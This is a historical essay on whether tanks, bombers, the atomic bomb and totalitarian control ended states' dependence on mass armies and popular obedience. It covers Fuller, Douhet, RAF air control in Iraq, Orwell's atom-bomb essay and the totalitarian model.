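France's number fell because Germany defeated it in six weeks. Britain's stayed level, but more of its people worked in war industry. In June 1945 the British army alone had nearly three million members, about fifty times Fuller's estimate for 1946.

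Tank forces were a small part of even the German army, which was the most famous for them. In May 1940 Germany had ten armoured divisions out of about 157. By June 1941 it had 21 out of roughly 208, partly because Hitler had cut the number of tanks in each one. Most of the other divisions moved on foot, and horses pulled their guns and supplies. A German infantry division in 1939 had around 5,000 horses and fewer than 1,000 motor vehicles. The 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union used more than 600,000 horses, and Germany used about 2.75 million in the whole war, nearly twice as many as in the First World War.

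Horses do not explain the size of the armies, however, since the Americans and British hardly used them. The United States had ample fuel, steel and motor transport, and it still raised 89 army divisions, only sixteen of them armoured. Draftees filled most of the places in the armoured divisions and learned the work in months, which counts against de Gaulle's view that only long-service men could master such machines.

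War production needed people as well. In 1943 about 45 per cent of Britain's working population and about 35 per cent of America's were in the armed forces or making munitions and other war goods. American factories built more than 2,000 tanks a month that year, so Fuller's entire force of 1946 would have been less than one month's output.

### Why tanks did not replace the millions

The strongest evidence for the tank theorists is the fall of France. In May 1940 the French and the Germans had about the same number of tanks on the western front. *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (Doughty, 1974) gives 2,431 French tanks and 2,439 German. The French spread many of theirs out to support infantry, while the Germans massed theirs in ten armoured divisions. German tanks crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied armies. A small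 fraction of the German army had made the breakthrough, and about five million French soldiers could not save their country from it.

But the breakthrough left a long, thin corridor through enemy territory. The infantry divisions marching behind the tanks had to hold its sides and take the prisoners, and Germany then had to garrison what it had won. In 1945 it still had more than 300,000 servicemen in Norway, where there was little fighting. A few fast divisions can do so much in an attack because they can choose where to strike, but speed helps much less in an occupation, which needs troops wherever trouble might start.

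A quick victory might have spared Germany the need for large numbers of replacements, as it did in 1940. The Soviet Union was too large to defeat that way, and it kept raising new armies. It called up more than five million reservists in the first days of the invasion. By the end of January 1942 Germany had lost over 900,000 men there, killed, wounded or missing, and no professional army of 100,000 or 200,000 could have survived that. Louis Jacquinot, a deputy from Reynaud's own political group, had asked in the Chamber in 1937 who would replace the specialists if they suffered heavy losses. Machines were lost just as fast. The Soviet Union built about 100,000 tanks and self-propelled guns during the war and lost more than 90,000.

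Rivals also copied the weapon. A writer in The Spectator (1928) had asked how long Britain's enemies would let it keep the advantage of an armoured army, and predicted that the race would bankrupt Europe because each new machine would make the last one obsolete. Fuller's work circulated widely among German and Soviet officers, and a Potsdam publisher published de Gaulle's book in German as *Frankreichs Stossarmee* (1935). A small tank army has a large advantage over an enemy without tanks. Once both sides have them, the side with more men and factories can wear the other down, so each government has a reason to mobilise everyone it can.

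Being needed did not always give people leverage. Hitler and Stalin depended heavily on their subjects but gave them no political rights. In August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion, and the country could not have fought on for long without them. German military courts had around 15,000 German deserters executed. This fits the objection from slavery, that higher demand for labour makes coercion more worthwhile.

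### The score

The prediction that states would no longer need millions of soldiers was wrong for the period up to 1945. Tanks restored movement to the battlefield, much as Fuller and Liddell Hart had said they would, but states needed more soldiers than before and more workers too, so better tanks would not have made the prediction correct.

De Gaulle was closer to right than Fuller, because he expected the conscript army to remain and correctly argued that France should mass its tanks. He was wrong that this required professional soldiers, and his insistence on them probably made the left less willing to accept the tanks. Seeckt, like de Gaulle, had not planned to rely on a small army alone, and wanted a trained militia behind it.

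Spengler expected his predictions to come true by about 1980. The strongmen came early, but Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin all ruled through huge conscript armies and demanded far more from the masses than resignation. The volunteer armies came later, mostly in democracies. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States did so in 1973, and France's last conscripts left in 2001, long after de Gaulle had died. De Gaulle and Spengler were therefore right that some armies would eventually stop relying on conscripts, though Spengler was wrong about the politics that would accompany the change. Whether citizens lost bargaining power when conscription ended depends on why the mass armies disappeared. Between the wars, other officers believed that bombers, which could fly over armies, offered a faster way to do without mass armies.

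## Bombers as a way to govern and win wars without large armies

Between the wars, enthusiasts for air power claimed that a few squadrons could hold down a colony that had needed an army, and that bombers could win a war between industrial states by attacking cities before the armies had done much fighting. Hugh Trenchard, who ran Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in the 1920s, believed both claims. But the two kinds of bombing had different aims, since colonial bombing was meant to make tribesmen obey the government that bombed them, and bombing an enemy's cities was meant to make the inhabitants stop obeying their own government.

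### Iraq on the cheap

Britain captured three Ottoman provinces during the First World War, joined them as Iraq, and held them under a League of Nations mandate. In 1919, according to the historian David Omissi, the garrison still had 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops. In a memorandum of that April, now in the Qatar Digital Library (1919), an official expected three squadrons to let Britain halve the Indian force. In February 1920 Winston Churchill, the minister for war and air, thought aircraft with gas bombs could police the country with as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian soldiers, and he asked Trenchard for a scheme. Trenchard needed a peacetime job for the RAF because the army and navy wanted to take it over. He proposed ten squadrons, with regular troops doing little more than guarding the airfields.

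That summer much of Iraq rebelled. Omissi puts the rebels at about 131,000 men at their peak, perhaps half of them with modern rifles. Corum, in *Air Control*, counts 60,200 British and Indian troops there at the outset and says they needed nineteen more battalions to suppress the revolt. Britain spent £40 million and lost 1,040 soldiers, dead or missing, and perhaps 8,450 rebels died. Aylmer Haldane, the British commander, valued aircraft for reconnaissance and for attacking alongside his troops, but denied that aircraft alone could make a committed tribe submit. The government gave more weight to the £40 million. At the Cairo Conference of March 1921, which Churchill chaired as colonial secretary, Trenchard formally offered to take over in Iraq, and in October 1922 an air marshal assumed command of all British forces there.

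Replacing troops with aircraft saved Britain a lot of money in Iraq. According to MERIP's review *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), British military spending there fell from over £20 million a year to under £3.5 million in 1925. New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* reported in 1929 that five squadrons had replaced 33 battalions at less than a tenth of the cost.

That comparison overstates what aircraft achieved, because it starts from an exceptionally large garrison, left over from a war and a revolt, which Britain would have cut anyway. Turkey also claimed the northern province of Mosul, and in March 1923 a minister admitted to the Commons that the government had not made the reductions it had hoped for because it had no peace with Turkey (Hansard, 1923). The peace treaty came that July and was partly responsible for the later cuts.

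India and Iraq also took over part of the cost. Corum writes that when British army units left, Indian brigades replaced them at the government of India's expense. Iraq used its own revenues to pay for a new Iraqi army, which by 1926 had six infantry battalions and four cavalry regiments. Most of the men under the first air commander worked on the ground. Horne's *The RAF in Command* lists 15,000 Iraqi police and levies (local troops under British officers) and six Indian brigades, in addition to his eight squadrons and four armoured-car companies.

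### How a raid worked

When a tribe raided caravans or attacked officials, the army had usually sent a punitive expedition to march to the main village, burn houses and crops, and return. Under air control, the British practice of policing colonial territory mainly with aircraft, the RAF punished tribes by bombing them. J. A. Chamier, an RAF officer, advised in 1921 that the RAF should pick the most inaccessible village of the most prominent tribe and attack it with aircraft day and night, so that a threat would be enough afterwards. Arthur Harris, who commanded a squadron in Iraq and later ran Britain's bombing of Germany, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a full-sized village within 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants.

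Ministers found this hard to defend in Parliament, and the RAF came to emphasise what it called interference. It told a tribe by leaflet what it had done wrong and how to avoid attack. If the tribe held out, aircraft came back day after day to knock the roofs off huts, stop the ploughing and kill livestock until the leaders gave in. Horne counts only fourteen aircrew killed by enemy action in ten years. But the RAF often skipped the warning on India's North-West Frontier, and Corum writes that in Iraq it bombed several tribes for not paying their taxes.

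The bombing was also inaccurate. Of 182 bombs that the RAF dropped on the North-West Frontier in November 1928, 102 missed the target villages. The Air Ministry answered complaints about Iraq by saying, in effect, that accuracy hardly mattered. Officials argued that air control worked by terror, because everyone in a village believed that the airman overhead was looking at him (Satia, *Drones*, 2014).

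But people still had to choose the targets, and pilots could not always tell one tribe from another. The RAF therefore posted Special Service officers on the ground, who mapped villages, built relationships with sheikhs, told the squadrons what to hit and judged when a tribe was ready to give in. In one account that Satia quotes, tribesmen considered it a duty to welcome such an officer as a guest, even when he told them he was mapping their villages in order to bomb them. Without these officers and the Iraqis who talked to them, the squadrons would have suffered from the "information starvation" that Lyall and Wilson found in mechanized armies. *The Legacy of Air Control*, a thesis on the scheme, gives the officers, the levies and the armoured cars more of the credit than earlier historians had.

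Bombing often worked for a year or so against a small tribe with a harvest to lose, but it did badly against rebels with political aims. The RAF bombed Sulaimaniya, the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for months without noticeable effect on his supporters. Driving him into exile took three years and columns of soldiers and police. When he returned in 1930, the British forbade bombing villages because they feared it would win him recruits, and they left most of the fighting to the Iraqi army. During the Arab revolt in Palestine, which began in 1936, Harris recommended a 250-pound or 500-pound bomb for each village that "speaks out of turn". The army turned him down, and Britain sent thousands more soldiers instead.

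Churchill and Trenchard were partly right about air control. Britain did need far fewer soldiers to hold Iraq, as they forecast, though the policy cost more than they advertised. But Britain still needed Iraqis, and used more of them as soldiers and policemen every year. Aircraft did not take away Iraqis' political say either. The revolt of 1920 had pushed Britain into ruling through an Arab king, and Iraq became formally independent in 1932, though Satia notes that the RAF stayed until the revolution of 1958. When a nationalist government turned on Britain in 1941, airmen and levies held the RAF's main base at Habbaniya, but Britain needed troops from India and Palestine to regain control of the country.

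The British public did lose some influence. Satia argues that officials wanted the scheme to be cheap partly to keep it out of taxpayers' control, at a time when newspapers were demanding withdrawal. Governments later hoped drones would do something similar.

### Douhet's frightened public

The best-known version of the second claim comes from the Italian general Giulio Douhet. *The Command of the Air* (Douhet, 1921) begins with an example from trench warfare, in which one man defends a trench behind barbed wire and attackers need a minute to cross the open ground in front of him. If his gun fires one shot a minute, two attackers are enough, because he can hit only one. If it fires 30, they need 31. Better guns had therefore required bigger armies, and Douhet proposed to avoid this problem by flying over the trenches.

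He thought defence against bombers was hopeless, because the defender could not know where to look and would have to be strong everywhere. He argued that each side should accept the damage it suffered and try to inflict more, sooner. He imagined an air force that could destroy fifty areas a day, each 500 metres across, with about a thousand aircraft and "only a few thousand men" to fly them. He thought about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs would be enough for a city centre. After a day or two, people would flee to the countryside, and they would soon rise up and demand peace, before their army and navy had mobilised. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the book made little impression at first, but soldiers and sailors attacked the 1926 edition, which openly called their services obsolete.

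Douhet wanted to win wars without a mass army, but his theory depends on the masses still mattering politically. The generals and ministers will not stop the war, so the bombed population has to, and it can because the government cannot carry on without it. This is close to consent theory, with bombing used to make people withdraw their obedience.

Fuller, the tank theorist, similarly predicted in 1923 that an air attack with gas on London would sweep the government away in "an avalanche of terror". Neither man explained how a terrified crowd would overcome its own police. Sharp's condition, that people without organisations of their own can seldom resist a ruler, applies even more strongly to people who have just lost their homes.

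### Wells's dictatorship of airmen

Wells gave airmen a longer period in power in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a fictional history of the future. After war and plague ruin the old states, the surviving aeroplane and shipping operators organise a conference of scientists and technicians at Basra in 1965. The movement that grows out of it takes over the world's transport. When Italian nationalists revolt, its air police have a gas that knocks people out for about 36 hours. Historians in the book call the later regime the Air Dictatorship.

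However, the movement rules mainly by issuing the world's money, controlling most of the supply of paper and teaching the young, and relies little on the gas. Wells also recognized that it would need many people. By 1975 it has just over a million full members, two million candidates in training, three million other employees and seven or eight million pupils, and its leaders already worry about running out of able and loyal people. The dictators retire peacefully in 2059, because the citizens they have educated no longer need them.

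Airminded, a blog on the history of air power, traces the idea in Wells's work that aircraft would first destroy the old irrational society and then help build a rational one. Wells also showed the limits of bombing in his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), in which German airships force New York's leaders to surrender but carry too few men to occupy the city, and its people go on fighting.

### What the bombing surveys found

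Britain came close to Douhet's specifications on the night of 30 May 1942, when it sent 1,047 bombers and about 6,000 airmen to Cologne. They killed nearly 500 people and wrecked thousands of homes, but the city was working again within weeks. Douhet had also called for gas, which the bombers didn't carry, but the Allies later dropped more explosives and incendiaries on Germany than he had thought necessary.

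The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of more than a thousand civilians and servicemen, followed the armies into Germany to measure the effects of the bombing. Its 1945 summary report counted nearly 2.7 million tons of bombs dropped in Europe, and estimated that they had killed 300,000 German civilians and made 7.5 million people homeless. Many historians now put the deaths higher. The survey found that Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, but "continued to work efficiently as long as the physical means of production remained". Morale was lower in bombed towns than in others, though very heavy bombing lowered it little more than moderate bombing did. These findings came partly from interviews with about 3,700 Germans, questioned by the power that had just defeated and occupied their country, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect, but it is clear without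 the interviews that Germans did not revolt.

The Survey's staff partly blamed the regime, writing that the "power of a police state over its people cannot be underestimated". This cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain had no revolt either. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists had warned the British government to expect three or four million cases of panic and hysteria in the first six months of bombing, but nothing like that happened. The historian Richard Overy gives a better explanation in *The Bombing War* (2013). He argues that people who had lost their homes relied more than ever on the state for food, shelter and evacuation. If he is right, bombing made people less able to refuse their government, which is nearly the opposite of what Douhet expected.

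German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while the raids grew heavier. The Survey estimated that bombing cost Germany about 9 per cent of its production in 1943 and 17 per cent in 1944. The smaller British Bombing Survey Unit concluded that attacks on towns had contributed very little to the final collapse of production, and gave most of the credit to attacks on transport. Raids on synthetic-fuel plants also cut their output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), thinks the surveys undervalued the 1943 raids on the Ruhr, which in his view halted the growth of arms production for months. Even on his account, bombing worked by disrupting the supply of steel and parts, not by turning Germans against the war.

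Italy and Japan come closest to what Douhet predicted. Allied bombers first attacked Rome on 19 July 1943, and six days later the king dismissed Mussolini. Workers in Turin and Milan had gone on strike that March after months of raids and rising prices. But Allied troops had already landed in Sicily, and it was the king and Mussolini's own colleagues who removed him. In Japan, 64 per cent of the people interviewed for the Survey said they had reached a point before the surrender when they felt unable to go on. But they did not rise up, and the emperor and a few ministers decided to surrender after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack. Fear of the public may have influenced them, since a former prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, had warned the emperor in February 1945 that defeat could bring a communist revolution.

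Douhet's largest error was about how many people air war would require. At their peak, the Allied air commands fighting Germany had about 28,000 combat aircraft and 1.3 million men. Nearly 160,000 of their airmen were killed, captured or went missing in action. The US Army Air Forces as a whole reached 2.4 million people. More than two million Americans were building aircraft in late 1943, and Britain's aircraft industry employed about 1.7 million people. Germany had close to a million people, including schoolboys of fifteen and sixteen, serving its anti-aircraft guns, though Douhet had called air defence a waste of resources. The Allies still had to raise armies of millions to invade and occupy Germany.

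Douhet was wrong that a few thousand airmen would replace the mass army. He was also wrong that bombed populations would force their governments to make peace, but there his mistake was to overestimate the power of ordinary people. Wells's forecast failed too. The dates he gave have passed, and no group of airmen ever acquired a monopoly of flight, because governments built their own air forces and the crews nearly always obeyed them.

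## Orwell's 1945 forecast that the atomic bomb would end popular revolt

Bombing had required far more people than Douhet expected. Then, on 6 August 1945, a single aircraft with twelve men aboard destroyed most of Hiroshima. Ten weeks later, the novelist and journalist George Orwell suggested in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article for the left-wing British weekly *Tribune*, that such a weapon might leave people unable to revolt against rulers who possessed it.

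### The price of the weapon

Orwell thought the most urgent question was how hard the bomb was to make. While it was still a rumour, many people believed that almost anybody could build one once physicists had split the atom. That would have made small states equal to great ones and weakened every state's power over its citizens. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries could make it.

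The price mattered because Orwell thought that despotism generally tends to follow, with some exceptions, when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. Almost any country could make muskets, and he credited them with the success of the American and French revolutions. Rifles were harder to make but cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. He thought every military development since the rifle had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and he thought the number might fall to two.

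Orwell expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. The great states would then probably agree tacitly never to use it on one another, and would use it or threaten to use it only against people who could not retaliate. Since none of them could conquer the others, they could go on ruling the world between them. The bomb might finish the work of "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt", and the world might become as "horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this would mean that the threat of revolt was low in every period.

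Orwell thought that only a new weapon or way of fighting that did not depend on huge industrial plants might reverse the trend. He gave no date for any of this, and he hedged with "may" and "suppose" more often than people who quote him tend to remember.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had made a similar assumption about revolt in an article he began three days after Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wanted an international authority to own all the bombs. He thought it would be irresistible and would face at worst a few brief revolts, which it could easily put down. He doubted that governments would agree to such an authority, and expected that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would reduce the world to small farming communities. Orwell described a third possibility, a long hostile peace between two or three owners of the bomb, and this is what happened.

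### What he got right

Orwell called this hostile peace a "cold war", and was one of the first to use the phrase in that sense. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China did not yet have the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union never openly went to war with each other. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

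Orwell may have been right about the peace for the wrong reason. The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that the memory of two world wars, and general satisfaction among the victors, would have kept the peace without the bomb. Nobody can test this. The rest of Orwell's political forecast was less accurate, because the world did not settle into three sealed empires, and nine states now have nuclear weapons.

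Orwell was also wrong that the bomb's owners would use it against people who couldn't retaliate. American officials considered doing so in Korea and Vietnam, and hinted that they might, but never did. His conclusion about revolt depended on this prediction, since a weapon does not stop the weak from rebelling if its owner will not use it on them.

### Rebels against nuclear powers

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 144 thirty years later, and most of the new members were former colonies. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, during its war against Algerian nationalists, and gave up Algeria two years later. The United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967 and half a million troops in Vietnam the next year, but it lost the war. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after losing about 15,000 soldiers, and the United States left in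 2021. Lyall and Wilson found a low rate of government victories over insurgents after 1918, and their data cover the first sixty years of the nuclear age.

In 1966 four scientists who advised the Pentagon examined whether small nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage, because soldiers scattered through forest make poor targets, and that American bases would be very good targets if the Viet Cong ever got such weapons.

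Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, gave a more general explanation in the introduction to *Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983). He argued that the aim in war is to destroy the enemy's organisation so that the enemy can no longer resist. Weapons of mass destruction could do this to Europe, with its crowded cities and complicated division of labour. The Viet Cong had a dispersed organisation that Americans hardly recognised as one, so the Americans killed people and counted the bodies. Most of the dead were outside the organisation, which survived.

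Guerrilla war was very nearly the exception that Orwell had allowed. It already existed when he wrote. Mao Zedong had published his theory of it in the 1930s, and Yugoslav partisans had just fought the Germans in much the same way. In 1949 the Soviet army adopted a weapon well suited to it, Mikhail Kalashnikov's automatic rifle. Factories have since made an estimated 70 to 100 million of these rifles. A recruit can learn to use one in days, and by Orwell's rule it is about as democratic as a weapon can be.

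Orwell knew that rebels could get rifles, but he did not foresee how eagerly the great powers would arm them. If two states are permanently hostile and dare not fight each other, each has a strong reason to arm the other's rebels. From 1986 the United States gave Afghan guerrillas Stinger missiles, which one man could carry and which could bring down a helicopter that cost many times as much. The Afghans could never have made a Stinger, so by Orwell's rule it should not have helped them. The cold war that Orwell predicted therefore made revolt easier in some places, contrary to his forecast.

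### Why the bomb is little use against a ruler's own people

A government facing a revolt usually wants its people back at work and paying taxes. A nuclear weapon would kill the rebels along with their neighbours, the police and the families of the government's own soldiers, and would ruin the city the government wanted to keep. Rebels know this, so they have little reason to believe a nuclear threat.

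Quigley distinguished weapons that kill from weapons that make people obey. A policeman can use a baton to get a prisoner into a van because he can vary its force, from a tap to a blow that knocks the prisoner out. Someone with a hand grenade can only kill the prisoner or threaten to, and neither will get a prisoner who flatly refuses into the van. Likewise, someone with an atomic bomb can destroy a city or threaten to, but can't make its people obey if they refuse.

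South Africa came closest to testing Orwell's forecast. By 1989 its white minority government had built six atomic bombs with foreign enemies in mind. It also faced strikes, boycotts and uprisings in the black townships, against which it could not conceivably have used them. It dismantled the bombs, and in 1994 it handed power to an elected government. In August 1991 opponents of reform in Moscow took control of the Soviet state and its roughly 30,000 warheads, but they couldn't get their troops to storm the Russian parliament. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved without using any of the warheads.

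Some rulers are willing to destroy their own cities. The Syrian army killed perhaps 10,000 people or more in Hama in 1982, and Russia flattened much of Grozny, the Chechen capital, in two wars between 1994 and 2000. Both used artillery and conventional bombs, so a nuclear weapon would have added little beyond radioactive fallout. Even so, Russia lost the first Chechen war to a population of about a million, and after the second it needed Chechen militias to control Chechnya.

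The bomb probably does help governments against revolt indirectly, by deterring foreign intervention. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, the United States stayed out partly for fear of nuclear war. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his case in defence of their own weapons. But the Soviet Union used tanks and infantry to crush the Hungarian revolution, and it depended on those soldiers to obey. Rulers with the bomb have needed obedience as much as rulers without it, so the forecast that the bomb would end popular revolt was wrong.

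### The rule without the bomb

Orwell's rule might still hold for the tanks and aircraft on his list, where the evidence supports it better. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, found that between 1820 and 2010 modern weapons spread worldwide faster than economic development, and that this held back democracy. They quote Orwell's rule approvingly in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, where they argue that modern arms let a small loyal force hold off large crowds. At the same level of income, autocracies with more advanced arms than the median autocracy were half as likely as the others to become democracies.

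Their *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (2025) counts how many of 29 technologies each state had adopted, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. It covers only conventional arms and leaves out ballistic missiles because governments rarely use them at home. Hariri and Wingender found that in autocracies after 1900 with less advanced arms than most, allowing for income, an outbreak of popular resistance was followed by a 15-percentage-point higher chance of democratisation a year later. In autocracies with more advanced arms, resistance made no clear difference. Advanced arms did not protect rulers against military coups, which is unsurprising because the plotters have access to those arms.

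Most of the gap between well-armed and poorly armed autocracies comes from the years before the Second World War and after 1989. The gap was much smaller in the four decades after Orwell's essay, when his rule should have been clearest.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a ruler who fears revolt may buy better weapons. To address this, Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's arms from those of other countries, giving more weight to nearer ones. The method requires foreign arsenals to affect a country's politics only through its own arsenal. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis. The main results held when they left out any one country, decade or region, and when they gave newer weapons more weight. They were less sure that the predicted arms were unrelated to income, trade and war, as the method also requires, but limited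 computing power made this check rough.

Together, these findings are moderately good evidence that tanks and aircraft have helped some autocrats survive without conceding anything. They don't establish that the price of weapons decides who holds power, which is essentially Orwell's rule.

### Quigley's longer version

Quigley tried to make the same idea precise. He called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with a year's savings or less and learn to use it in weeks or months, and "specialist" if it was expensive and hard to use. In about 1880, the best weapons in the world were probably the Winchester rifle and the Colt revolver, and an American could buy either for not much more than a hundred dollars. When most men can get the best weapons, he argued, no minority can easily force a majority to submit. In medieval Europe the best weapons were the armoured knight and the castle,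 and it took more than a hundred peasants to support one mounted fighter, so a small class of fighters ruled.

Quigley divided Western history since the Stone Age into alternating periods of amateur and specialist weapons. The last amateur period ran from 1780 to 1917, and the democratic period that went with it ran from 1830 to 1934. Weapons have been specialist since 1917, and he labelled the politics since 1934 authoritarian. Politics lagged weapons by fifty years in one case and seventeen in the other, and a theory with a delay that flexible can fit a lot of history. Sachdeva (2023), in *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms*, notes that Quigley died with his history complete only to about 1500, so he never wrote the detailed account of the modern period that might have answered this objection.

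The rule has exceptions. In the 1870s, close to Quigley's golden age of amateur weapons, Black citizens were a majority in Mississippi and South Carolina. Bands of armed white men used cheap rifles and revolvers to terrorise them and bring down the governments they had elected, and by the end of the century nearly all Black citizens there had lost the vote. The white minority won because it was better organised and the federal government stopped intervening. Guerrillas in Vietnam and Algeria also won with light arms, but then set up one-party states.

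On the other hand, West Germany, Italy and Japan became democracies soon after the war that had made tanks and bombers dominant, and about thirty more countries followed between 1974 and 1990. The first of these was Portugal, where rebel officers drove armoured vehicles into Lisbon in April 1974. The government sent tanks against them, but it depended on the crews to use them, and a gunner refused an order to fire.

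Ancient Athens fits the rule even less well. Its warships were costly, but each needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens, and Hariri and Wingender note that Aristotle linked galleys to radical democracy and cavalry to oligarchy. The number of people a weapon needs may therefore matter more than its price. Quigley partly recognized this when he observed that democracy did better in periods when men walked to war, because more of the community had to fight. A rule based on numbers of people would explain why the bomb looked so threatening in 1945, since only a handful of people were needed to deliver it and the tens of thousands who built it in factories were easier to overlook.

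In 1961, Quigley hoped for weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile and so revive democracy (reproduced in Independent Institute, 1983). Guerrillas did become that effective, but democracy seldom followed where they won.

### Burnham, and the charge against Orwell

Harry Hogan, who wrote the foreword to Quigley's book, used a different term, "managerial bureaucracy", for the politics of the specialist age. His table, reprinted on the blog Isegoria, pairs it with an army of specialists from 1935 onward. The idea of rule by managers came from James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist. *The road from Eton College* (Flewers, 2025) names him as a major influence on Orwell.

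In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham argued that capitalism was dying and that socialism would not replace it. Power would pass to the executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers who actually ran production. They would abolish private property, crush the working class and keep the benefits for themselves, with a mass of semi-slaves at the bottom. The world would divide into three super-states, centred on Germany, Japan and the United States, which would fight over the remaining territory but be unable to conquer one another. Orwell took his three empires from Burnham, but replaced Germany and Japan with Russia and China.

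Seven months after the atom bomb essay, Orwell compared Burnham's predictions with the dates on which he made them, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. In 1940, with Germany victorious, Burnham assumed that Germany would win the war and leave Russia alone until it had beaten Britain. With the Germans outside Moscow, he wrote as though Russia were already breaking up. In the winter of 1944, with the Red Army advancing, he thought Russia was close to conquering all of Eurasia. Each time he predicted that whatever was happening would continue. Orwell blamed the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible, and said it also led people to expect changes to come faster and more completely than they ever do.

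Much of Orwell's later criticism of Burnham also applies to his own essay. He had noted that the number of great military states had fallen from five to three, projected a further fall to two, and written that every development since the rifle favoured the state. This was easy to believe in October 1945, because three victorious governments with vast armies were dividing up the world. He also gave little weight to how slowly change happens, which he later accused Burnham of ignoring, since no single invention was likely to take the power to revolt from everybody. By May 1946 he had reversed his main point, writing that a slave empire of the kind Burnham imagined would not last "because slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society".

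The charge of worshipping power doesn't fit Orwell, who plainly dreaded what he described. Unlike Burnham, he also named the development that would prove him wrong. He did not extend every trend, either. After two world wars in thirty years, many people expected a third, but Orwell thought the bomb would probably prevent it. He was right about that, but wrong about the end of popular revolt, where he had assumed that recent history would continue.

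In 1946 he also predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, without saying when. The regime fell 45 years later. For much of that time, many Western scholars thought the people of a modern dictatorship could not overthrow it.

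## The claim that modern dictatorships could not be overthrown from within

In the 1950s the argument shifted from single weapons to whole systems of government. According to the totalitarian model, some dictatorships, above all Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, used modern technology to control society so fully that revolt from within was impossible. Harvard political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave the model its standard form in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956).

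### What the theorists claimed

Friedrich and Brzezinski identified these dictatorships by six traits: an official ideology, a single party that usually had one leader, a terroristic police, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. According to Brooker's *Non Democratic Regimes*, they gave the last four a technological dimension. In their revised 1965 list, reproduced in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, they called control of mass communication "technologically conditioned" and "near complete". In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (1969), they described the system as autocracy adapted to "twentieth-century industrial society".

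Each of the four technological traits blocks a way of resisting. Secret police remove the organisers, and censors stop discontented people from finding out how many others feel the same. Civilians have nothing to match the army's weapons, and a state that runs the economy can take away a dissident's job. If all this works, people cannot refuse to obey, however much the ruler depends on their obedience.

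Brzezinski (1956), in *Totalitarianism and Rationality*, wrote that totalitarian regimes were "not likely to perish through internal revolt", with two exceptions. Revolt might succeed if an outside enemy was already threatening to destroy the regime, as in Italy in 1943, or if the ruling movement was still on the verge of imposing total control, as in Argentina when Perón fell in 1955. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedrich, Brzezinski Prophesy Reds Will Stir Up Asian Revolt* reported a third exception when Friedrich and Brzezinski's book came out in January 1957, soon after an uprising in Hungary. They thought an internal revolution unlikely "except in the satellite countries", the eastern European states that Soviet troops kept communist. This exception makes it harder to judge whether the forecast was right than most later accounts suggest.

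Katharine Chorley, a British writer, had reached a related conclusion in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) by studying past revolts. She argued that rebels cannot defeat a professional army that is free to use its full strength, but can win when something such as defeat in war, the soldiers' own grievances or contact with the crowd cripples the army. The Spectator's *Armies and Revolutions* (1944) summarised her thesis as the claim that the political position of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. Barany's essay of the same name (2013) starts from this point and tries to predict what generals will do, based on the condition of their army, state and society and on foreign pressure.

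The last well-known version of this claim came from Jeane Kirkpatrick, an American political scientist whom Ronald Reagan later made ambassador to the United Nations. *Dictatorships and Double Standards* (Kirkpatrick, 1979) criticised President Carter for abandoning friendly dictators in Iran and Nicaragua. She argued that a traditional autocrat rules through relatives, friends and an army loyal to him personally, so his regime collapses when he goes. Communist regimes, she argued, claim authority over the whole of life, and the century gave "no grounds for expecting" that they would transform themselves. She based her argument on organisation and ideology and wrote little about technology.

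### Arendt and Hungary

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt gave a more extreme account than Friedrich and Brzezinski, one that offers no reason to expect a revolt. As Brooker summarises it, totalitarian movements recruit isolated people, and terror then keeps them isolated. The secret police first destroy real opponents, then invented ones, and finally pick victims at random.

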